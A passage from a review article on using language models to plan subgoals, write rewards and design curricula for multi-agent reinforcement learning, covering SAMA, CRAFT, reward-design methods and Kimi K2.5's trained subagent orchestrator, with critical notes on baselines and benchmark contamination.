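When the team performs the task, the language model plans in rounds. In each round, it proposes the team's next goal and splits it into one subgoal for each agent. In one Overcooked kitchen, for instance, the onions are in the left room and the pots in the right. If the goal is to make onion soup, the left cook's subgoal might be to put an onion on the counter between the rooms, and the right cook's to move an onion from the counter to a pot. The trained policy then chooses the individual movements.

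If the Python function shows that an agent has failed, SAMA prompts the language model to explain why. It then resets the game, replays the earlier subgoals to return to the same point and tries a new plan, up to three times. The prompt includes a worked example from MiniRTS, a strategy game. In the example, a planner orders a second barracks, but the manual allows only one of each building, so the correction is to rule out that subgoal and choose another.

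### What SAMA achieved, and where it failed

The first test used five Overcooked kitchens, each with two cooks who shared a reward of 20 for every soup delivered. Over 10 seeds, SAMA came close to or beat the best existing methods while using 10–20% of their training experience. MASER, LDSA and ROMA did poorly.

This saving is uncertain. Some of the strongest competing methods, such as FCP and COLE, train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but the comparison measured how well agents played with partners they had trained with. Li and colleagues also left out of their results the steps spent on failed plans and replays. These retries improved performance markedly, but they require returning the game to exactly the same state, which is usually impossible with a team of real robots.

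In MiniRTS, two agents each controlled half of an army and received a reward only at the end, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. SAMA performed nearly as well as RED, a method whose commands came from a script that knew which units the enemy would build. However, SAMA's agents started from RED's trained policy and continued training on the same script's commands, while ROMA, the other baseline, learned from scratch. The language model supplied SAMA's commands only in the test games, so the result shows that the model could write good commands for agents that already knew how to follow them, but not that its subgoals made the game easier to learn.

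GPT-4 was the default planner, although an appendix names GPT-3.5 for at least part of the work. GPT-3.5 did much worse. In Overcooked, the reward functions that the language model wrote led to slightly worse results than hand-written ones. The published function for "place one onion on the crafting table" returns 1 whenever the ingredient is valid and the table isn't full, so an agent could earn the reward without adding an onion.

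SAMA failed completely on a two-agent version of FrozenLake, in which the agents must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The agents observe only their own and each other's coordinates, so they have to find the holes by exploring. A language model's general knowledge doesn't include where the holes are in a particular lake. The two other language-model planners that Li and colleagues tried also failed.

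Overcooked is an easy test of what a language model can work out for itself. The research version of the game dates from 2019, so GPT-4's training data probably included papers about it and perhaps its code. SAMA also gives the model a manual based on four of those papers. That is reasonable for a practical tool, since a designer would read the manual too. But to test whether a model can divide an unfamiliar task, researchers would need a new game whose rules don't resemble those of any published game.

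### CRAFT: a language model writes the curriculum

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to a sub-task curriculum. It uses a language model to divide a task for several robots into a sequence of sub-tasks. The robots train on these in order, starting each sub-task with the weights learned on the previous one. In one task, two robot arms must lift a pot and keep it level. The sub-tasks include approaching the handles, grasping them and making a small first lift.

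The language model writes several candidate curricula and merges them, because a single attempt may be too simple, needlessly long or aimed at the wrong task. It defines each sub-task by quantities the simulator can measure, such as each arm's distance from its handle. A language model then writes the reward as Python code, and an algorithm such as MAPPO trains the team.

After each round of training, a vision-language model uses snapshots of the robots and numerical records of their movement to judge whether they have succeeded. If they haven't, a second vision-language model suggests a correction based on how each part of the reward changed during training. For example, the arms at first failed to raise the pot by the required 5 centimetres. The reward for lifting was 80 times the square of the height, which was too weak compared with the reward for balance. The revision removed the square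 and raised the weight to 200. If the code measured height in metres, this increased the reward at 5 centimetres from 0.2 to 10. The arms then learned to lift the pot.

CRAFT allows three such revisions per sub-task, which was enough in the experiments. Each revision requires another round of training, so a curriculum of four sub-tasks could need up to 16 rounds.

In the other two tasks, a pair of four-legged robots had to pass through a narrow gate without colliding, or use a seesaw to get one of them onto a platform. Choi and colleagues report that CRAFT learned coordination that was difficult to achieve by ordinary training, even with rewards written by people. The gate policies also worked on real robots. All three tasks came from earlier published work, so the language models' training data may have included the tasks or rewards for them.

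CRAFT automates much of the designer's work, but a person still supplies a description of the environment, an example reward and helper functions, such as one that measures the pot's tilt. The sub-tasks divide the work only across time, so CRAFT doesn't form smaller sub-teams or merge them. All the robots are present in every sub-task and share one policy, and only the reward changes between stages.

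CRAFT's vision-language model checks whether the robots have learned a sub-task, but not whether the sub-task helps with the target task, so the robots may learn a useless step and move on. If they still fail at a step after three revisions, CRAFT keeps the best policy so far and moves to the next step. LOTaD can check before training that its sub-tasks together complete the task, because the task is a state machine, but this can't be proved for a task described in ordinary language.

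### Subgoals and rewards without a curriculum

Other successors to SAMA automate a smaller part of the design. In *Language-Driven Coordination and Learning in Multi-Agent Simulation Environments* (2025), a language model gives every agent a new subgoal at each time step, based on a summary of the whole state. The agents receive the subgoals as inputs or as changes to their rewards. An additional training loss encourages them to follow the subgoals and is meant to make them less dependent on the language model.

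Several methods use a language model mainly to improve the reward. In *LERO* (2025), the model writes rewards and extra features for the agents' observations, then revises both over several generations according to how well the teams learned. Three learning algorithms improved as the revisions went on, and VDN gained most. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) does something similar for platoons of vehicles. It prompts the model to add a part to the best reward so far, remove one, change the weights or try a completely different idea. In Wu's traffic-light method, the model fills in a fixed Python template, which limits the effect of a bad suggestion.

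These methods find errors by training on each proposal and checking the results, but a poor result doesn't show which part of the reward caused it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) therefore gives the language model direct measurements of which actions the reward favours and how it credits cooperation. To test whether these measurements help, the paper compares its method with a language-model agent that has the same tools but not the measurements.

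### Coordinators that learn to delegate

In other work, the team itself consists of language models. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator creates other agents (subagents) while working on a task, gives them sub-tasks that can run in parallel and combines their results. The set of subagents is not fixed in advance, so the orchestrator might create 32 of them to summarise 32 videos but none to answer a simple question.

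Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes how the company trained such an orchestrator. The orchestrator has one tool for creating a subagent with written instructions and another for assigning it a task. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations, like the results of a web search.

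Moonshot froze the subagents to avoid unclear credit assignment and unstable training, problems that also occur in teams of robots. The orchestrator then only has to learn how to use subagents whose abilities don't change.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ × *r*_parallel + λ₂ × *r*_finish + *r*_perf.

The last term, *r*_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because it might otherwise learn to do everything itself, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. On its own, this reward would encourage the orchestrator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so *r*_finish rewards completed sub-tasks. Training gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only *r*_perf remains by the end.

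The training also limits the number of critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run in parallel. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 20, 30 and 50 steps, the stage counts as 51 critical steps, although the agents took 101 in total. Dividing the same work more evenly, into 33, 33 and 34 steps, would reduce the count to 35. Adding a fourth subagent would reduce the count only if it shortened the longest job.

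### How much better than one agent?

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on two public tests and one of its own. BrowseComp's questions require long web searches, and WideSearch requires collecting many items from different sources.

| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Much of the BrowseComp gain seems to come from avoiding a memory limit. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and the single agent failed automatically if it ran out of room. When it could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9 per cent, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 percentage points to 3.5. A swarm also avoids the limit, because each subagent has its own context and returns only the useful results.

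The swarm could also do more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps, but each subagent had up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls between them. Moonshot also designed its own test to favour tasks that agents can do in parallel. The clearest benefit is speed. On WideSearch, the swarm reached the same scores as one agent in a third to less than a quarter of the time.

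None of these comparisons shows how much the orchestrator's training contributed, because the single agent has no subagents. An untrained orchestrator with the same tools would be a better baseline. Moonshot does report that accuracy and the use of parallel subagents both rose during training.

Later versions allow up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and *Agent Swarm*, Kimi's help page for the K3 version, still describes the same training method. Single agents have also improved. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scored 90.4 per cent on BrowseComp with a context window of a million tokens (pieces of text) and without discarding any history, and doesn't mention a swarm. The K2.5 swarm's advantage on this test may therefore have depended partly on K2.5's smaller context window. But K3 is also a stronger model in other ways, so its score doesn't show that swarms have stopped helping.

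The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that Kimi was the only industrial system in its sample whose makers explicitly reported training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Claude Code's documentation, for example, describes subagents but does not report such training. In research, *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator to choose from a pool of agents with different abilities, costs and tools. It also records which sub-tasks depend on others, so that independent ones can run at the same time.

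### Dividing the work is different from ordering the training

A swarm's sub-tasks are meant to get work done, whereas drills are meant to teach skills. Kimi's subagents already have the skills they need and learn nothing from their sub-tasks. The orchestrator divides each request as it arrives, and may divide the next one differently. It learns how to divide work, but its divisions don't set the order in which agents practise skills.

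Moonshot trained the orchestrator partly in stages, starting with small subagents to save computation and switching to larger ones later. The shrinking extra rewards also resemble the changing rewards in CURO, although they encourage delegation instead of removing a penalty. Neither kind of staging trains agents on separate sub-tasks before bringing them together.

If the workers learn too, the order of training matters again. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) alternates between training a designer, which creates a team for each problem, and training the agents that carry out its plan. When each turn lasted one training step, neither had time to adapt to the other, and training collapsed after about 150 steps. Turns of 10 or 30 steps were much more stable, and 30 gave the highest final reward. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) instead trains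 a planner first and then the agent that answers the question. Both use the Qwen3-8B model with separate sets of added weights, and both start by imitating examples from GPT-5-mini.

Other systems train the whole group or do without a coordinator. *s³* (2026) trains every agent in a swarm on a shared reward, much as teams are trained in games. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), the agents submit sealed bids for each decision, and the winning agent decides.

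*ChipMATE* (2026) comes closest to the procedure of training sub-teams first. One agent writes chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and the other writes Python code. Each first trains alone on its own kind of problem, and then they train together, comparing their results and using any mismatch to improve their code. According to the paper, they train separately first because, if either partner is consistently bad, the rewards from working together are too noisy for either to learn much. The same reason would apply to footballers. But the system's designers chose the two jobs, so no coordinator had to discover them.
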